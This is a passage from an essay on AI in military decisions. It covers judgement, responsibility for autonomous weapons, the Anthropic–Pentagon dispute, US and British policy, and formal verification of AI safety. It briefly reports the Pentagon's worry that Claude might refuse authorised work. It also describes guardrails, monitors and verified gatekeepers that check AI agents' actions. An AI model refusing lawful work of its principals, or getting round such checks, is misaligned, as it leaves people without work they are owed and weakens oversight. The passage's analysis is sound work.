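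People often use evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others. A record of chatbot errors, for example, is good evidence that machines aren't ready, but it has no bearing on whether a flawless machine should decide who dies.

### Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay have made a detailed case about war. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war, not less. They had set out the steps of the argument in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020):

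1. Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. Prediction here means filling in missing information from available data, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where the tank will go.
2. Prediction is only one of the four parts of a decision. The others are data, judgement and action.
3. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. Cheaper prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgement.
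4. In war, reliable data are scarce and people disagree about aims, so armed forces will need more human effort to supply both.

Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" to mean specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In a military operation, this includes setting the objectives and the limits, such as the rules of engagement.

The case of the Chinese ship illustrates the four parts. The data are the cargo list, the intercepted signals and the ship's route. A system might use these to predict an 85% chance that the ship is carrying parts for a nuclear weapon. Commanders must then judge how much it matters to stop such parts and how bad it would be to board an innocent ship. The action is to send the boarding party or keep it back, and whatever the party finds in the hold becomes new data.

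Suppose the commanders value seizing real nuclear parts at 100 points and count boarding an innocent ship as a loss of 300. If p is the probability that the parts are on board, boarding is worthwhile when

100p > 300(1 − p),

which means when p is above 0.75. At 85%, they should board. But if they fear that boarding an innocent ship could start a war with China, they might put the loss at 1,900 points. The threshold then rises to 0.95, and the same prediction means they should leave the ship alone. No further evidence about the cargo would show which figure is right.

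People don't always have to make such judgements afresh. If they can define in advance when to take each action, a machine can apply a single human judgement to thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a medical comparison. Some diagnoses lead to an obvious treatment, so a developer could build the treatment into the software, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies a good deal from patient to patient. They sort military tasks in a similar way:

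| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Targeting is risky because a clear instruction doesn't make up for bad data. Even if everyone agrees that a drone should attack enemy tanks and spare civilian lorries, the drone may mistake a lorry for a tank.

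The third, economic step of the argument seems the weakest. If a system could establish for certain what the ship was carrying, commanders would no longer need to weigh 100 points against 300 or 1,900. They would only need to know that seizing nuclear parts is better than letting them through, and that leaving an innocent ship alone is better than boarding it. Better prediction can therefore make a hard judgement unnecessary. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model a choice between a safe action and a risky one, and find that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. The comparison with butter also assumes that machines can't supply the judgement.

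The fourth step is stronger, because it depends on facts about war rather than on the price of prediction.

### Uncertainty about the enemy

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A computer can work out where a shell will land, but nobody has an accurate model of how an enemy commander will react to it, and much of the relevant data can't be observed directly. CSET concludes that no system can fully eliminate uncertainty about what the enemy will do, so commanders who use AI to support their decisions still need human judgement.

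Enemies also adapt, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever adversary to change any problem that AI becomes good at solving. If US forces had a system that excelled at finding nuclear parts on cargo ships, smugglers might switch to fishing boats. A hostile government might even make a harmless ship look guilty so that Americans would board it in front of cameras.

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay adds that commercial AI has succeeded in conditions that war doesn't offer, such as abundant data and many opportunities to practise. He revives an objection by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas pointed out that military software became reliable only because people kept repairing it in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried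 computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

These arguments show that no decision-maker, human or machine, can be certain about an enemy, but they don't show that people guess better than machines. Only measurement can show which is right more often. A better reason to involve people is that somebody has to notice when the situation has changed so much that the data no longer apply, a task Goldfarb and Lindsay give to human judgement. The recent ARC-AGI-3 results make it less obvious that machines can't learn to do this, although the benchmark's games had no enemy.

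### Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and Cantwell Smith

Philosophers and computer scientists made deeper versions of the argument long before modern AI. Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that computers have no way to tell what is relevant. Suppose a program contains a million facts about shipping and has to select the ones relevant to a suspicious vessel. It could use a rule to select them, but the right rule depends on the circumstances, so it would need another rule to choose the first, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs and live in a shared world, so what matters stands out to them.

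Dreyfus also argued that experts don't work by following rules. An officer new to boarding ships may go through a checklist, but an experienced one sees at once that a crew is behaving oddly and responds before being able to explain why. He called this skilled coping. If he was right, engineers who programmed experts' stated rules into a computer would get a system that performs like a beginner.

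Dreyfus was attacking symbolic AI, and his objections to hand-written rules have less force against neural networks. Language models now pick out the relevant facts in a long document fairly well, though not dependably. Dreyfus later accepted that networks avoided part of his argument, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and bodies. His record on chess is a reason for other sceptics to be cautious. In 1965 he mocked the poor play of chess programs, and two years later he lost a game to one. He said he had only been describing the programs that existed in 1965.

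Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, based his case on morality. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people ought not to hand certain decisions to computers, such as a judge's, even if computers can make them. He thought such decisions require an understanding that comes only from living a human life. But he also wrote that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody knew how to make a computer wise. This second argument, unlike the first, would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

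Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), contrasts judgement with what he calls reckoning, the kind of calculation at which machines can far surpass people. Judgement in his sense demands much more than in Goldfarb and Lindsay's, because the thinker must be committed to getting the world right and take responsibility for the result. An analyst with judgement understands that a report of nuclear parts in a hold refers to real objects, and cares whether they are there. A chatbot can write the same report with nothing at stake. Smith thinks that neither symbolic AI nor deep learning is on course to produce judgement, though he doesn't rule out that a machine could someday have it. He worries most that people will give reckoning systems work that needs judgement.

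Smith's account fits the way language models confidently state falsehoods. However, if Kalai and colleagues are right about why models guess, developers could reduce this by changing how models are scored, without making them care about anything. A system that checked its claims against the evidence and stopped when unsure would give a commander much of the practical benefit of judgement, even if it had no commitment to the truth.

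### What more general AI would change

Some of these premises would fail if AI became truly general. Dreyfus's argument about relevance would fail if a machine could handle unfamiliar situations as well as people do, and so would Goldfarb and Lindsay's premise that AI supplies only prediction. They wrote in 2020 that the excitement about AI came from machine learning, not from progress towards automating the human mind. If a system could interpret a vague order, recognise that the order no longer made sense and ask the commander what to do, it would be doing part of what they assign to people.

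A more general system would also need fewer examples, so the shortage of data would matter less. It still couldn't recover a fact that had left no trace in the evidence, and an enemy could still deceive it. People would also still disagree about aims. Two senators who agree on every fact about the ship can still disagree about whether stopping it is worth the risk of war. An AI system could explain their disagreement or suggest a compromise, but greater intelligence does not give it the authority to decide for them.

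Machines may also be able to learn judgement, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's narrow sense, from the decisions people make. Suppose commanders board ships when the probability of nuclear parts is 90% but not when it is 80%. Their threshold must lie between the two, so they treat the harm of boarding an innocent ship as four to nine times the benefit of seizing real parts. A program can calculate this from records of their decisions, without anyone stating a payoff. Developers do something similar when they train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers.

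This method has serious limits in war. There may be only a handful of cases to learn from, and the program will copy the commanders' mistakes and prejudices along with their wisdom. Commanders may also disagree, and averaging their choices could produce a policy that none of them would accept. Payoffs also change with politics. Boarding a Chinese ship a week before a summit is a different decision from boarding it a week after relations have broken down. The program learns what certain people wanted at a certain time, and somebody has to decide whether that still applies.

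Even so, the claim that machines can't judge in principle looks like the hardest of the three to defend. Nobody has proved it, and behaviour that once seemed to require human understanding has repeatedly turned out not to. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* notes that machine learning now performs impressively at translation and image recognition, where symbolic AI had stumbled. More recently, AI systems solved puzzles within two years that had seemed in 2024 to need new ideas. This history should make people cautious about claims that machines can't yet do something, but it can't show when any particular claim will stop being true. Machines also had huge numbers of examples to learn from in chess and translation, which they don't have for the decision to start a war.

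### Who is responsible when a machine kills

The best-known moral argument is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It could be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft would sometimes make choices they couldn't predict, or to blame the commander, who sent it on the mission but never ordered an attack on prisoners. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

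A more general system would make this problem worse, at least at first, because the more a weapon decides for itself, the less its makers and commanders control what it does. The problem would disappear only if the machine could itself deserve blame, and nobody knows how to recognise such a machine.

The main reply is that the people involved did make choices. A commander who releases a weapon knowing it behaves unpredictably is responsible for that risk, much like an officer who fires inaccurate artillery near a village. A manufacturer that hides bad test results is responsible for the consequences. Sparrow considered the artillery comparison and answered that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of the choices.

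The reply works well when a commander has been reckless or a company dishonest, but less well when everybody has been careful and a well-tested weapon still kills the wrong people. In that case perhaps nobody is to blame, as with some aircraft accidents, and the dispute is about whether deaths in war may ever be accidents of this kind. A ban could also lead to deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers because they don't act from fear or revenge. If he is right, insisting on a human decision would mean accepting more civilian deaths so that somebody can be held responsible for them.

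It can also be hard to find out what happened. The Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that two Ukrainian drones accidentally hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country, on 7 May 2026. Ukraine's government blamed Russian electronic interference. According to Western officials, one theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had been aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them. If so, blame might fall on the Russian jammers, the Ukrainian commanders or the engineers who wrote the targeting software. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread judgement across so many people that "everyone is responsible, and no one is".

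### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two uses of Claude models that Anthropic's contracts excluded: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon wanted both restrictions removed. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each restriction. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on moral grounds, calling it incompatible with democratic values. But he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and that today's leading AI systems are not yet reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the systems' reliability, and that the Pentagon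 had not accepted.

The Pentagon held that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), it insisted on being free to use technology it had acquired for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, reports that the department had publicly denied intending to remove humans from targeting decisions. There is a good case for leaving decisions about military use to the government, because voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that software won't refuse a lawful task halfway through an operation. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military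 decisions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went well beyond finding another supplier and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from dealing with it. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although she said the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude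 to refuse authorised work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports.

Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. The Pentagon's argument was about who decides, while Amodei was partly questioning what the technology can do. He didn't say how reliable a system would have to be, or in what conditions, so it is unclear what result would show that his "not yet" no longer applied. Even a very reliable model might not satisfy him, because he also said that such weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't exist today.

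### US policy on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon kept this wording when it revised the directive in 2023, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2023). The directive allows autonomous weapons if officials certify that the weapons meet its standards. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) explains that the phrase has no formal definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. The article reports no evidence that the United States has deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, and no direct official denial.

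The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen. Just Security gives an example where this is unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is doubtful whether a person chose those targets and whether the commander is responsible if the drones break the laws of war.

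Policy is now moving towards more autonomy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline fell in early September, but it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). On 30 September, Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes it as still a concept, with a target date of October 2027.

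The Pentagon's supervision of its AI projects looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the office that helps staff apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

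### British policy on choosing targets

Britain has made firmer promises. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In 2024 the government told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But in late May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to take the human out "when required", because its adversaries wouldn't care about having one. The government had begun reviewing its rules on uncrewed and autonomous systems that February.

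Carns said his view was consistent with existing policy, and the policy's wording allows that claim. Britain told the United Nations that a fully autonomous weapon is one that operates without "context-appropriate" human involvement, or outside human responsibility. A minister could argue that in a fast enough attack, the appropriate involvement is to switch the system on. An older British definition, which the ministry has since withdrawn, was even more permissive. According to Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, the ministry reserved the term for machines able to understand higher-level intent, so a missile that chose its own target would not have qualified.

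Carns argued from the need to keep up with rivals and offered no evidence that machines choose targets well. The pressure is real, though, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. A British commander whose drones lost contact this way would have to call off the attack or let them continue alone. International law requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* warns that Britain's plans for AI-assisted targeting put that duty at risk.

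## Whether an AI system's reliability can be proved in advance

A commander who lets drones continue without their operators has to decide beforehand how far to trust them. Good test results would help, but the best reason for trust would be a mathematical proof that the drones will never do anything forbidden. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, produces proofs that a model of a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do.

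Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending these methods to powerful AI systems. They want developers of risky systems to provide quantitative guarantees, which they think tests alone can't supply. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also note that about a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The bridge example supports modelling more than proof, because engineers calculate the loads on a bridge and add a margin without proving that it will stand.

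### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Unlike the world model in LeCun's design, it can be separate from the AI system, and it is meant for checking the system rather than helping it plan. A safety specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then certifies that the system meets the specification in the model, either by proving it for every case or by setting an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier may check each output instead of the system's inner workings.

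Suppose a drone must stay out of a no-fly zone around a hospital. Once a second it measures its distance from the edge of the zone and sets its speed. Engineers assume that the reading is never wrong by more than 2 metres, that the wind never exceeds 3 metres per second, and that the drone flies at exactly the speed it sets. A large neural network may propose any speed it likes, but a small filter enforces two rules:

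- If the reading is r metres and r is at least 5, the drone may fly at most r − 5 metres towards the zone in the next second.
- If the reading is below 5 metres, the drone must fly directly away from the zone at 3 metres per second or more.

When the reading r is at least 5 metres, the true distance to the edge is at least r − 2. The drone flies at most r − 5 metres towards the edge and the wind pushes it at most 3 metres closer, which leaves at least (r − 2) − (r − 5) − 3 = 0 metres. When the reading is lower, the drone flies at least 3 metres away from the edge and the wind pushes it back at most 3, so the distance doesn't shrink. This proves that a drone that takes off outside the zone never crosses the edge.

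The certificate guarantees that the drone stays out of the zone, whatever the neural network proposes, only if all three assumptions hold. In a wind of 4 metres per second, the drone could drift over the edge, and an enemy who fed it a false position could steer it into the middle.

Dalrymple and colleagues have a simple way to allow for such doubts. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof covering n steps will meet its specification with probability at least

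(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the drone's assumptions have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each second, an hour's flight has 3,600 steps and the guarantee is about 99.6%, which allows a violation in about one of every 280 flights. Matching the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would require the assumptions to fail at most once in about 3.6 trillion seconds. That rate has to come from measurements of wind and sensors because no proof can establish it, so even a system with a perfect proof depends on testing.

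### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a version for situations in which nobody can write down an accurate model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI. It would estimate how probable various explanations of the data are and use those estimates to answer questions, without having goals of its own. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also serve as a guardrail that checks the actions an AI agent proposes.

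Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and there are three possible explanations for an odd pressure reading:

| Explanation | Probability | Chance that opening the valve causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty gauge | 70% | 0.1% |
| Partly blocked pipe | 25% | 1% |
| Runaway reaction | 5% | 40% |

The overall risk is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.3%. If the plant's limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1% and open the valve.

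This is a weaker guarantee than the drone's. Calculating the exact probabilities is usually infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and think engineers could at least estimate the remaining error. But the average leaves out the risk from any explanation the system hasn't considered, and somebody still has to define "serious harm".

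*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes something between the two. An agent would learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier could analyse. Some earlier work has measured how far such a simplified model departs from the original, and a proof could use that measurement as an error margin.

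### What engineers have verified so far

Verifying a neural network means proving something about its output for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks use units that output zero when the sum of their weighted inputs is negative. Suppose a network has two such units, max(0, x − 3) and max(0, 7 − x), and adds their outputs. If x is between 4 and 6, each unit's output is between 1 and 3, and adding these ranges proves that the result is between 2 and 6. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no test could do. But the result is actually always 4, because one unit's output rises as the other's falls. If the specification requires a result below 5, the network meets it, but this quick method can't prove that.

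An exact method has to account for which units are at zero and which aren't, and each extra unit can double the number of combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks that advised unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network would advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 units, far fewer than a large language model, but even that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations (about 10⁹⁰). The software could rule out most of them without checking each one.

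Dalrymple and colleagues note another limitation besides size. Without a world model, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For example, it can prove that the network advises a right turn, but not that the two aircraft will then miss each other.

Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that learned to add. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the researchers proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The speaker calls this a toy example, and d'Avila Garcez's doubts about extracting rules from large language models still apply.

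Safety filters like the drone's avoid the problem because engineers have to verify only the filter, not the network. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing specifications for such controllers is already routine, for example for robots that must avoid collisions and drones that must stay in a safe region. Nora Ammann, who directs Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, describes a fuller version in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller takes over when necessary, and one certificate covers all three. Her programme aims to achieve this but has not yet done so.

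Conventional software has the best record of being proved reliable in advance. In a DARPA programme called HACMS, verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood prolonged attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that seL4's proofs had taken about 20 person-years for roughly 8,700 lines of code. Ammann mentions that an AI model recently rewrote a 16,000-line program by itself. At seL4's rate, the proofs for that program would take about 37 person-years. Ammann also says that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with system size.

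### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple. Its original goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

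In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to pay a team to develop machine learning for the purpose. ARIA (2025) explained that its leaders now expected general AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought they would probably have chosen none of the applicants. They moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann, who now leads the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

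The first applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects to test whether AI can help write proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their subjects range from ways to contain AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Ammann lists power grids, medical devices and industrial plants as later applications, but as of May 2026 she reported no certified AI controller in any of them. The programme ends in late 2027, so it may finish without trying the full proposal on a physical system. Ammann says it is starting with cybersecurity because the threat is urgent and the prospects for progress are unusually good. The second reason fits the evidence from seL4 that proofs work best for software.

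### OpenAI's machine-checked mathematics

Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024, at least in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, the language that AlphaProof uses.

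*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that a wrong sign, an error Lean would reject, had invalidated an argument in one of the three, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

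A Lean proof can still mislead readers about what it proves. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to write and check the formal version. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that the flaw is probably not fatal, because Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Such mismatches are more likely when a specification is about drones or hospitals, because its terms are less exact.

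Making proofs easier to produce helps most when the proof was the main obstacle, as it was for seL4. It also makes it possible to use an AI system that nobody trusts. Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggests in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such a system could submit each design or action with a proof that it meets its specification, for a small trusted program to check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker. Omohundro also reported that experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, which would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The forecast about theorem proving looks good. ARIA's new projects should give some idea of whether the safety applications will follow, since proofs about commercial software are often long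 and tedious, and engineers must update them whenever the code changes.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that some limits are permanent. It reports a proof that even simplified forms of checking what a system's own outputs mean are NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problems grow. Omohundro responds to similar arguments that engineers don't need to verify every possible program, because they can design their own to be easy to verify. That is a good answer for new software, but it doesn't help much with an already trained neural network.

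### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the main case against the proposal. He points out that proofs apply to symbols, and no set of symbols fully captures the world a machine acts in. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely or even that a broken transistor wouldn't stop the program. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

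The gap is widest in biology. Dickson argues that proving a new DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. He also asks how the buyer of a DNA machine could know that it matches the one in the proof and has no hidden flaws or back doors. The buyer would need to inspect the hardware repeatedly. Ammann accepts that people need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them, and her programme is looking for ways to provide that reason.

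Supporters have several replies, one of which is to prove something narrower. A reader who commented on Dickson's essay objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested DNA machines that can't make certain known pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair correction, and such a machine would be useful, but it wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence that wasn't on its list of pathogens.

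A different reply is to make the model conservative, so that it allows for more than is likely to happen. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for people, whose behaviour no one can predict precisely. A model could assume that a pedestrian might move in any direction at up to running speed, and the verifier would have to prove that a robot is safe in every case. But a cautious system can do less. If the drone's engineers allowed for winds of 10 metres per second instead of 3, it would have to start turning back 12 metres from the zone instead of 5. It could no longer use a 20-metre corridor between two such zones, and if its top speed was 8 metres per second, the engineers couldn't prove it safe at all.

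A monitor can also check the assumptions during use. If the drone's wind gauge shows 4 metres per second, the drone can land. Dalrymple and colleagues want self-driving cars to have monitors and backup systems for this reason. Such a design works only if a safe fallback exists, and the monitor may miss an assumption that nobody wrote down.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Tests do rely on assumptions, but a test in the real world exposes a system to things its designers never thought of, such as dust on a sensor, while a proof covers only what the designers put into the model.

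### Words that resist definition

Even with a perfect model, writing the specification would still be difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a measure that usually matches people's judgement may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for that measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

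"Civilian" is at least as difficult. International law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and nobody can tell that from a camera image. A rule that treats anyone with a gun as a fighter would make a target of a farmer guarding his animals, and real fighters who knew of the rule would hide their guns. "Hostile intent" depends on a state of mind, so people can disagree about it even when they have all the evidence.

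One possible solution is to write the specification in logic and use neural networks to define terms that are hard to formalize, such as "civilian". A verifier could then prove that a drone never fires at anyone its network labels a civilian. But if the network mistakes a child for a soldier, the drone can kill the child without violating the proven property. Reasoning shortcuts in hybrid systems cause a similar failure, in which the system applies sound logic to a symbol with the wrong meaning.

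Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. Engineers can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, but they can require a car not to hit anything solid. This works well for machines that should avoid everyone, but not for a weapon that is supposed to hit some people and spare others, because nobody can define the difference between the two groups.

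Even for software, it is difficult to prove that a program will not cause harm elsewhere. A critic commenting on Dickson's essay accepts that engineers can prove a program will always behave as they intended. But the critic argues that they can't prove it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the proof would need to include every system the program might affect. Dickson accepts that AI will help with writing proofs, but sees little evidence that it will soon help with writing models and specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that AI systems could propose specifications and find cases where two versions conflict, though people would still have to choose between them.

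### The decisions that come closest

Decisions made entirely inside a computer come closest to meeting the conditions for a useful proof. Whether to accept a login, run a piece of code or release a secret key depends on digital facts, and engineers can define a wrong answer exactly. These decisions can have very high stakes, for example when the computer controls a power station. Attackers can still steal a password or tamper with the hardware, but no input they send can make a correctly verified program break its rules.

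Engineers could prove that a drug pump never delivers more than a set dose per hour, or that a plant's controller starts a shutdown when the pressure passes a certain level. The quantities are measurable, the equipment has known tolerances, and stopping is usually safe, although it isn't for an aircraft in flight or a patient who needs the drug. Such proofs rule out particular disasters but don't show that the system's decisions are good, since a pump that stays within its limit can still deliver the wrong drug.

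Proving a medical diagnosis system reliable is much further away. Dalrymple and colleagues include diagnosis among their examples, but their approach needs a model of human physiology and disease, which Dickson's figures suggest won't exist for a long time. A judge's sentence has no agreed measure of correctness, and military targeting and intelligence analysis also involve opponents who try to make the model wrong.

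In the case of the Chinese ship, engineers could have proved that the military's software would not issue a boarding order without an authorised officer's credentials, but they could not have proved that the officer had checked the report.

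## Whether testing can show reliability against rare events and adversaries

Engineers have to test a system when they can't prove that it is reliable. Safety engineers, who assess aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, hold that such tests measure the reliability of a whole system in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's "reliability" is loose shorthand for its reliability in one environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

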